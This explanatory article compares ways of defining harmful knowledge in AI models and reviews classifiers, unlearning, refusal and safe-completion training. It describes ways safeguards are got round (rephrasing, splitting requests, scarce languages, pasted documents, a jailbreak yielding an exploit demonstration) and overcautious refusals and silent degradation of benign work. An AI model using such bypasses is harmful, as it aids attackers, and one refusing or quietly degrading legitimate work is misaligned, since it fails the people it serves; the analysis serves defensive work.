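# Defining harmful knowledge in AI models: by requests, answers, training documents or facts held

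## What a definition of harmful knowledge has to do

In AI safety, harmful knowledge means information that an AI model could give to someone who would use it to hurt people, such as how to turn a pathogen into a weapon or break into a hospital's computer network. Developers and governments want to keep some of this information from some people, but it is less clear whether the forbidden thing is a question a user types, an answer the model gives, a document the model learned from, or a fact it now holds. A safeguard built around one of these may do nothing about the other three.

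A definition of harmful knowledge has to be precise enough for an engineer to work out what to block or remove, and for an outside tester to recognize a breach. A rule that a model must "forget" how to help with bomb-making is too loose. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) pointed out in *Position* that someone still has to choose whether the system should block only step-by-step instructions for the weapon or the broader chemistry as well.

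### How a model learns, and what the safeguards are for

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It contains a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are called the model's weights. During pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run a vast collection of text through the network, much of it from the internet. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Nobody writes facts into the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

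Training produces a set of weights that encodes many facts about chemistry, history and people's lives, with no index to where each one is stored. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stressed that nobody can find and delete a single fact in the weights as cleanly as an engineer can delete a row from a database. The dependable alternative is to train a new model without the offending documents, which is often too expensive for a large model.

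After pre-training, developers adjust the weights further in post-training, using smaller amounts of chosen material, such as sample answers that people wrote or people's ratings of the model's own answers. The finished model computes each response from its weights and a prompt, which is whatever the user submits, from a one-line question to a set of pasted documents. Most people use models only through systems such as ChatGPT, in which the developer has combined models with other software, including filters.

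Developers can intervene at several points in this process. Refusal training is further training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. It targets the model's behaviour, and the knowledge needed to answer may well remain in the weights. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests, answers or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful, even when the main model would have answered. Much earlier, developers can filter dangerous documents out of the training data, in the hope that the model never learns their contents.

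Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove some knowledge, some behaviour or the influence of some data. Stopping a model from saying something (suppression) is not the same as removing it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding goal. The developer supplies a forget set, a collection of examples showing what to remove. Afterwards, the system should neither show nor retain the knowledge in those examples, and should do everything unrelated as well as before.

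Export controls are older than any of this and come from law. A government lists sensitive goods, software and technical information, and requires a licence to transfer them to certain foreign recipients. The controls restrict who can receive an item, and the list has to describe each item precisely enough for exporters to know whether they need a licence.

Where a safeguard sits matters because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Bogen and colleagues note that system-level filters do not come with the weights, so whoever uses the model next gets whatever the weights encode but would have to rebuild a classifier.

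### Information hazards and dual use

The standard term for the danger posed by true information is "information hazard." The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." One of his examples is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owners will be home.

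He also distinguished several ways information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, that a capable person could develop without being given the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public. This helps an adversary narrow down many options to the ones worth pursuing. So the common defence that the information is already on the internet does not fully establish that a model's answer was harmless.

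Bostrom's definition fits AI models a little awkwardly in two ways. First, it covers only true information, and models are often wrong. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) tested an unlearning method on hazardous biology questions and found that the altered model got 97.5% of them wrong. Yet at least one of three AI judges found usable hazardous detail in 16.9% of its responses. Presumably a wrong answer can still contain some correct dangerous details. Second, the definition concerns the spread of information, but a model may hold a fact without ever outputting it. "Possible spread" can cover that case, but the definition doesn't specify how likely the spread has to be.

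Most of the knowledge that worries people is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Lee and colleagues give the standard example that the facts that make vaccine development possible also lower the barrier to making a biological threat. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, treats dual-use concepts as harmful only in certain contexts, and leaves out topics on which even a question is risky. Context can also include who is asking. Barez and colleagues mention detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals need but which is dangerous in other settings.

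Lee and colleagues measured the overlap between hazardous biology questions and ordinary virology exam questions by recording a model's internal state just before it answered each one. On a two-dimensional map of those states, 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Reducing 5,120 dimensions to two can make points look closer than they are, but the model's behaviour also suggested overlap. Plain refusal training cut its accuracy on the hazardous questions from 79.2% to 1.9%, but also led it to refuse 97 of the 166 virology questions. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with unlearning, called "concept bleeding", in which changes to the weights that target either hazardous or benign tasks degrade the other because the two share vocabulary and patterns of reasoning.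 Any definition of harmful knowledge therefore has to separate hazardous material from benign material that overlaps with it.

### Four definitions and a bank vault

There are four main places to draw it.

An input-centred definition locates the harm in the user's request, so a prompt is forbidden because of its topic, wording or apparent intent. An output-centred definition locates it in the answer, which is forbidden because of what it says or enables, whatever the user asked. Under the dual-use rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026), for example, an answer fails if it leaves a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal. A data-centred definition locates the harm in named training documents, whose influence on the model must be absent or removed. A proposition-centred definition locates it in facts, and requires that the model not hold certain propositions. A proposition is what a sentence says,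 and sentences in different wordings or languages can express the same one.

Suppose, for example, that a bank's vault opens with the secret code 7481. A staff memo states the code. The staff handbook describes it only as the bank's founding year reversed. An anniversary brochure, which the bank hands out to anyone, gives the founding year as 1847. A developer has trained a language model on all three documents, among other data.

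- The input-centred definition forbids the question "What is the code to the vault?", even if the model has no idea of the answer.
- The output-centred definition forbids any reply that gives away 7481 as the code, even to a user who only wanted a poem about the bank.
- The data-centred definition, with the memo as the named document, forbids the memo's influence on the model. It has no quarrel with a model that gets to 7481 from the handbook and the brochure.
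- The proposition-centred definition forbids the model to hold that the vault opens with 7481, in whatever words, and whether or not anyone ever asks.

In Bostrom's terms, the memo is a data hazard. The handbook's hint is closer to an idea hazard, since it doesn't include the number but a burglar could use it to get the number. The brochure is harmless until somebody points out that the date matters.

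A system can satisfy one of these definitions while violating another. If it refuses every question about the code but includes the code in a poem, it has enforced the input-centred rule and broken the output-centred one. If the developer retrains a model without the memo, the model fully satisfies the data-centred rule even if it still works out 7481. Yoon and colleagues state that a model that has correctly unlearned the named documents should still be able to answer if the remaining data contain the same information. The proposition-centred rule is incomplete until someone decides whether it covers the deductive closure of the permitted facts, meaning everything that follows from them by stated rules.

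Real safeguards divide along the same lines. Lee and colleagues propose a method that refuses 33 of the 166 innocent virology questions, far fewer than plain refusal training does, while holding accuracy on the hazardous questions to 17.9%. It teaches the model the hazardous answers but ties them to a special marker, which the developer withholds when the model is in use. Someone who cares about answers should probably count this as progress, but anyone who wants the model not to hold the facts would have to reject it from the start.

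### Two meanings of "input"

The word "input" causes trouble because it can reasonably mean either the documents that go into training or the prompts that go into the finished model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an input as the data or prompt that someone submits to an AI system, which the system turns into an output. Lee and colleagues, however, say that filtering training data "modifies inputs". Bogen and colleagues use the word in both senses, writing of "training-data inputs" and of "input filters" for users' prompts.

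Suppose the developer of the vault model announces that it has removed all harmful inputs. "Inputs" could mean training documents or requests. If the developer removed the memo, the model was never trained on a document that states the code outright, but a burglar can still ask for it. If the developer filtered out requests for the code, the model was still trained on the memo and may hold 7481 in its weights. One critic can object that filtering inputs leaves the model's knowledge untouched, while another objects that it makes the model ignorant, and both can be right about the kind of filtering they have in mind. Much of the argument over whether to define harm by inputs involves this confusion. Using "input-centred" only for requests and "data-centred" only for training documents would avoid it.

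A user who has a copy of the memo can also paste it into the prompt, and a model that never trained on it can then reason about it. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about unlearning in general, that a prompt can bring back exactly the information the developer removed. A data-centred rule does not count this as a failure, since the pasted memo had no influence on the weights.

### Four tests

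Four questions help to compare the definitions. Does the definition still apply when the wording changes, so that the code becomes "seven, four, eight, one" or "the combination"? Does it still apply when the conversation moves into French? Does it still apply when someone combines harmless parts, as with the handbook and the brochure? Can anyone check whether the developer has met it?

Safeguards regularly fail to withstand the changes in the first three questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. Yoon and colleagues report that paraphrases and multilingual questions often recover content that a model had supposedly forgotten. Barez and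 colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous ability by recombining the benign knowledge it has kept.

A safeguard can let a harmful request through either because it fails to apply the definition correctly or because the definition doesn't cover the request. Suppose the bank's rule forbids any message containing the words "vault code". A request in French doesn't break the rule, so a filter that lets it through has worked as intended. If the rule instead forbids any attempt to learn the code, the French request does break it, and a filter that lets it through has failed. Better engineering can reduce such failures, but it can't help with requests the definition doesn't cover.

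Failing a test is not always a fault in a definition. A person with a legal right to have a record deleted may want only that record gone, and a rule that ignores what the model could infer from other sources may then be enough. Barez and colleagues regard privacy and legal compliance as the most viable use of unlearning because the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data. A rule that narrow would be alarming if applied to a weapon recipe, which the model might still be able to infer from other sources.

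What an auditor can check depends on what they have access to. An auditor who asks the vault model a thousand questions and never sees 7481 learns something about its answers to those questions but little about its weights. Searching a complete copy of the training data would show whether the memo is in it, but not what the model will tell a customer who has read the handbook.

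## Harm defined by the request

An input-centred definition of harm is a set of forbidden requests. A system breaks the rule whenever it complies with one of them, regardless of what its answer contains.

Nobody can list every harmful request, so developers describe them by wording, topic or apparent intent. To protect a bank's vault, a rule about wording could forbid any message that contains "vault code". A rule about topic could forbid all questions about opening the vault, however users phrase them. A rule about intent could forbid messages from people who seem to want to rob the bank. The wording rule takes one line of code, but a burglar can get round it with a synonym. The intent rule is much closer to the bank's concern, but somebody has to infer intent from the text, and a burglar can lie about it.

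A request can also include more than the user typed. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's automated checks cover everything the model reads. A file or a web search result can therefore trigger a block.

### Learning the boundary

In refusal training, developers collect requests and pair each with the reply they want, a refusal for some and real help for the others. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the model tends to reply that way. The model extends the pattern to requests outside the collection, and the resulting division between what it declines and what it answers is its refusal boundary. No document states where the boundary is, so developers have to find it by testing. It can easily be in the wrong place. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model that had learned to refuse hazardous biology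 questions also refused more than half of the ordinary virology ones.

More training can change which requests a model refuses. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for defensive security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the model has a "lower refusal boundary" for legitimate work of this kind, meaning that it refuses fewer such requests.

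A request classifier does the same sorting outside the model. Typically it estimates how likely a request is to belong to the forbidden set, and the system blocks the request if the estimate passes a threshold set by the developer. Because the classifier is separate, the developer can retrain it, or relax it for one customer, without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names on this basis. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations must apply to use it.

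Fable's classifiers check for harmful outputs as well as harmful requests, so the system as a whole combines output-based and request-based definitions of harm. But Anthropic's published rules mostly describe tasks a user might ask for, and they show in unusual detail how a request-based definition works in practice.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. A US export order took it offline for part of that month. After restoring access, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

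| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences); writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
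| Benign use | Debugging; installing security patches; working out what a piece of malware does | Allow |

Anthropic concedes that every security skill is dual-use, including those in the top row. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection, but Fable 5 won't help them do it. A task is prohibited mainly because it would help attackers far more than defenders. The categories therefore grade kinds of task by who benefits overall, so an individual request in the top row may be innocent.

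A request's category depends on what the user wants done as well as on the topic. For example, asking how a piece of malware works is benign, but asking for help debugging the same malware is prohibited.

One item on the list is hard to define by the request. Fable 5 was supposed to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", which means finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. A programmer who asks for a security check of some code sends the same message whether the code contains a well-known mistake or a flaw that only Fable could spot. The uplift depends on the flaw and on what rival models can do at the time, and neither is stated in the message. Anthropic later dropped this restriction. From September 2026, Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, allowed anyone to look for flaws in source code, although writing exploits remained off limits, according to Anthropic's *System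 Card* (2026).

### The safety margin and the fallback

A classifier can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones, and changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

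The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary lets through requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic considers a jailbreak that Amazon researchers discovered to be of this kind. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

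The margin makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. *Redeploying Fable 5* uses it for any benign request that the system blocks, including those in the margin. The *System Card* uses it for blocks that the classifier was "not intended" to make, which seems to exclude those in the margin. Blocking a programmer's harmless question in the margin would therefore be a false positive only under the first definition.

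When a classifier flags a request, the system normally sends it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, and tells the user it has switched. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this is safe because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The same question can thus be forbidden for one model and acceptable for another, which makes sense if the worry is capability gain but would be odd if the question itself were the harm.

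Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the fallback reduces performance for legitimate users. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with Fable's safeguards on, and 60.9% as Mythos.

At first Anthropic did not apply this arrangement to certain requests about building advanced language models. Its policy was to make the model less effective without telling the user. After what the programmer Simon Willison called a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologized and switched to a visible fallback. A secret limit is particularly bad for people the classifier has misjudged, because they can't appeal a restriction they don't know about.

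### What the biology update changed

When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers defined harm crudely, by topic, and blocked almost every question about biology. Someone who wanted help reading a blood test got a weaker model instead. Anthropic's tests had suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

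Anthropic released the finer version of its biology classifier on 7 August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate restricted content from allowed content. They described benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and tested it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

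The old rules blocked nearly all questions about biology. The new rules also depended on the type of biology and what the user wanted it for. They allowed interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, studying biology and many clinical tasks. They still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic argues that these restrictions should stay because benign and dangerous research can involve the same steps. The scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, isolated toxic components of snake venom. The update separated everyday questions from professional ones, but did not try to identify which virologists were malicious.

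The 85% figure measures the fall in how often the system switched models, and a laxer classifier would produce the same fall. Anthropic's evidence that the classifier didn't just become laxer is its check that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes the figure more narrowly, as a fall in blocks on benign questions about elementary biology and medicine.

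Anthropic loosened the rules further in later versions. It said Fable 5.1 would interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often over cybersecurity, partly because the model now allowed searching for flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that interruptions fell again with Fable 5.2 in November, by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. These percentages don't separate the effect of better engineering from the effect of Anthropic deciding to accept requests it used to forbid.

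### The nuclear classifier

Many of the relevant facts about nuclear weapons are secret, which makes the other definitions hard to use. A company would need to know classified information to recognize it in an answer, and a list of the facts a model must not hold would itself be a serious leak. A description of what a suspicious conversation looks like is easier to share.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of the country's nuclear stockpile, spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. Its staff then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, which the company announced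 in August 2025.

Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made adjustments, and they repeated the process. In principle, an official could confirm that a prompt was dangerous without explaining the relevant physics.

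The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Since all the errors were misses, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8% of all prompts is 5.2% of the harmful ones). If there were around 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. Flagging none of them is encouraging, but a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% could do the same by chance.

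Even a lower false-alarm rate would matter in real use, where conversations about nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get weapons information, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then see about a thousand false alarms for every real case.

The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these harmless exchanges. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. These results are decent evidence that the classifier recognizes the topic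 and some signs of intent, but they can't show whether Claude would have revealed anything secret.

### The case for judging requests

A request-based rule can work even when the people who enforce it don't know the dangerous facts. It can also block a request before the model starts to answer, so the user learns nothing from the model. A check on the answer may come too late. According to Anthropic's help page, a block can happen partway through a reply, when the user has already received some of it.

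Intent is also easier to see in a request than in an answer. Code that encrypts a hospital's files might look much the same in a backup program and in ransomware, but a user who asks for help holding the files to ransom has revealed the purpose. Anthropic refuses any request with stated malicious intent, even from customers with its highest level of cybersecurity access.

Competent criminals usually hide their purpose, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biological work look like ordinary research. But the main objection to an input-centred definition applies even without disguise. A tester working for a hospital and a criminal attacking it may both ask, in exactly the same words, for code that exploits the same flaw. A rule that depends only on the words has to treat them alike, so it either stops the tester from doing the job or gives the criminal the code. A better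 classifier won't help, because there is no difference in the text to detect.

Anthropic more or less accepts this in its account of high-risk dual use, which says that legitimate and harmful cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user can state both in the prompt, but the system has only the user's word for it.

### Checking the person

The usual response is to verify who is asking. The rule then applies to both the request and the person making it, so a known professional can get help that a stranger can't. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving in this direction, focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

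Anthropic's scheme for security work has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply, and may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing and exploit development. It is for organizations only, with up to 75 users, and applicants need evidence such as professional accreditation or past test reports. The target is two weeks, and reviews currently take longer.
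- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier. This narrows the objection considerably, since verification is needed only where a legitimate user plausibly exists. Verification can also be quick; a security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described a block in the morning and approval the same afternoon.

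Biology has similar programmes. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

Some of the drawbacks fall on the people the programmes are meant to help. Participants generally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organizations. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes participants as accepting closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. Some monitoring is hard to avoid, because checking someone's passport confirms who they are but reveals little about what they will do next. Anthropic also demands strong login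 security and short-lived access keys, presumably because a verified account would be worth stealing.

In an earlier help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic said that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users might still run into blocks. Independent researchers can't apply for the second tier, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers.

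Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of Fable 5's restrictions who thinks that concentrating such capabilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress". That seems too strong for cybersecurity, where individuals can now get the lowest tier of access in a couple of days. The criticism is more convincing for biology, where professional researchers still need approval to use the model's full abilities, and Anthropic's programme had only begun to enrol participants in September 2026.

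## Harm defined by the answer

When a developer can't tell a hospital's security tester from a criminal by their requests, the developer can instead check the model's answer before the user sees it. An output-centred definition is a set of forbidden answers, and the model can discuss a dangerous topic as long as it gives none of them.

### Strings, meanings and effects

A developer can describe the forbidden answers by the characters they contain, by what they say, or by what they enable someone to do. For the vault that opens with 7481, a rule about strings forbids any answer containing "7481". A rule about meanings forbids any answer saying that this is the code, in whatever form. A rule about effects forbids any answer that brings a burglar materially closer to opening the vault. The three rules often disagree:

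| Answer | String rule | Meaning rule | Effect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A florist's phone number ending in 7481 | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| "The code is seven, four, eight, one" | Allows | Forbids | Forbids |
| The times when the guards change shift | Allows | Allows | Forbids |
| "The code is 7481", after the bank has changed the code | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave filtering a formal definition. They use "censorship" for any method by which a provider regulates a model's inputs or outputs according to chosen constraints. Let Σ\* be the set of all strings that can be built from the model's tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. Let P be the subset of strings that the provider permits. A censorship mechanism is a function f:

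f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise,

where x′ is a permitted string such as "I am unable to answer".

The hard part is working out whether x is in P. Syntactic censorship looks for a pattern in the string, such as a slur from a fixed list. Semantic censorship depends on what the string means, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. A computer can check a syntactic rule quickly and with certainty, but the second row of the table shows that this may be of little use. An effect rule requires interpretation, as a semantic rule does, but it also requires facts about the world, such as whether the bank has changed its code.

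### Training a model to give safe answers

OpenAI moved towards an effect rule in August 2025, with GPT-5. Its earlier policy on wrongdoing required models to refuse any prompt that asked for "advice or instructions", or that closely resembled such a request. The new test is "meaningful facilitation", which means a response that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting can count as facilitation, while general information usually doesn't. Someone who asks which strategies car thieves use can therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods.

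*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the change with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework charge from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds a little more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second. OpenAI's shorter public account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, notes that someone asking such a question could be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives.

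GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request sounded like an engineering exercise. It referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and a licensed professional, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This is safer if the user is building a bomb, but a user preparing a real display gets less help than o3 would have given.

The new method, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request and OpenAI's written policy for that kind of request, and reasons about the policy before answering. Another model discards the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules. The examples show it when to answer in full, when to give only general guidance, and when to decline and suggest something else.

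The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two other models score each answer between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and somewhere in between for milder violations. The helpfulness score, h, is high if the answer does what the user wanted, or if it offers good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

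r = h × s

Some invented scores show what this formula encourages. A complete but severely unsafe answer (h = 1, s = 0) scores 0, and a curt refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) scores 0.1. General guidance within the policy (h = 0.6, s = 1) scores 0.6, but a more detailed answer that slightly violates the policy (h = 0.9, s = 0.7) scores 0.63. So safety is an absolute limit only for violations bad enough to make s zero. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", which seems stricter than the formula.

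The request still matters in this scheme. Both scoring models take it as input, and if a user says they want to blow up a building, the model is supposed to refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

### How it compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, generating four answers to each. A separate model sorted the prompts by apparent intent. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

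| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: effect of safe-completion training | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety; slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer; slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points; more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety; more helpful by over 1 point on a 4-point scale | Safer by 10 percentage points; more helpful |

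The gain in safety on dual-use prompts is the most important result, since refusal training handles these cases worst. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, a reply with safety advice 2, and one with suitable alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more informatively. The controlled model also did slightly worse on safety for malicious prompts about illegal activity. A model that gives partial help has more chances to reveal harmful information.

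Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably mild, and found that safe-completion models' mistakes were generally less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the new training left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

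Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The method therefore seems to do more than satisfy OpenAI's own graders.

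OpenAI was still using the approach when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, uses the rate of safe completions as the main measure for difficult conversations. It also applies the idea to actions, because a model that operates software can do harm without writing anything objectionable. On biology, Astra scored 0.998 for safety on the most severe prompts and 0.970 on dual-use ones, up from 0.943 and 0.911 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for avoiding needless refusals of benign biology prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that safety and needless refusals both improved overall, so the drop in biology appears to be an exception.

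### Judging the whole exchange

Developers can also apply an output rule with a separate classifier, but they have to decide how much of the conversation it reads. If a user asks whether the vault code is 7481 and the model replies "Yes", a classifier that reads only the answer can't detect that the model confirmed the code.

Anthropic had a version of this problem with an earlier system, in which one classifier read requests and another read answers in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement, an exchange classifier, that first assesses the request. Then, as the model writes, it checks the answer a few tokens at a time, together with the conversation that led to it.

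Testers tried to get past each system with a single method that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one.

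The rate therefore fell by about half, but testers found only two cases. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. A more persuasive argument for the exchange classifier is that it can, by design, detect a kind of harm that no classifier could find in the answer alone.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. Anthropic reduced this by having a classifier that needs little compute screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The final version also uses probes, which are very small classifiers that read the main model's internal state as it works. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got highly detailed answers to all eight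 questions.

The probes must score an answer before it is complete, but their training labels apply to the whole exchange. Because a dangerous answer may open harmlessly, Cunningham and colleagues designed the training so that a probe can score the opening as harmless and revise that score later. Under this approach, harm is a property of the whole exchange, which may contain no single sentence that a string rule could have flagged.

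OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Astra. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity for a closer look. A reasoning model then decides whether the response falls into a high-risk category, and the system uses that decision to determine what to block. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a broader rule for labelling whole conversations. A model applies separate definitions of harmful intent and harmful content, and the conversation counts as harmful if it meets either, so a conversation in which a user seeks help with a burglary counts even if the response contains nothing useful.

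### Why no filter can be perfect

Glukhov and colleagues argue that semantic censorship can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right verdict in every case. The argument concerns answers that contain computer programs, and it goes like this:

1. Some output rules forbid programs because of what they do. A rule against malware is an example.
2. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any algorithm. Programs can therefore be treated as descriptions of Turing machines, and a machine's behaviour can be defined as the set of inputs it accepts.
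3. The provider permits some behaviours and forbids others. If it permitted all or none of them, there would be nothing for a filter to decide.
4. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that for any such division of behaviours, no algorithm can correctly classify every possible program.
5. Software can easily tell whether a text is a description of a Turing machine. A filter that classified every text correctly would therefore classify every program correctly, which contradicts the theorem.

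So no filter can classify every text correctly. A 2024 version of the paper relates this to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop running. For example, a program might do a long calculation and print the vault code if the calculation ever finishes. To determine whether the program reveals the code, a filter has to determine whether the calculation finishes, and no method can do that for all programs.

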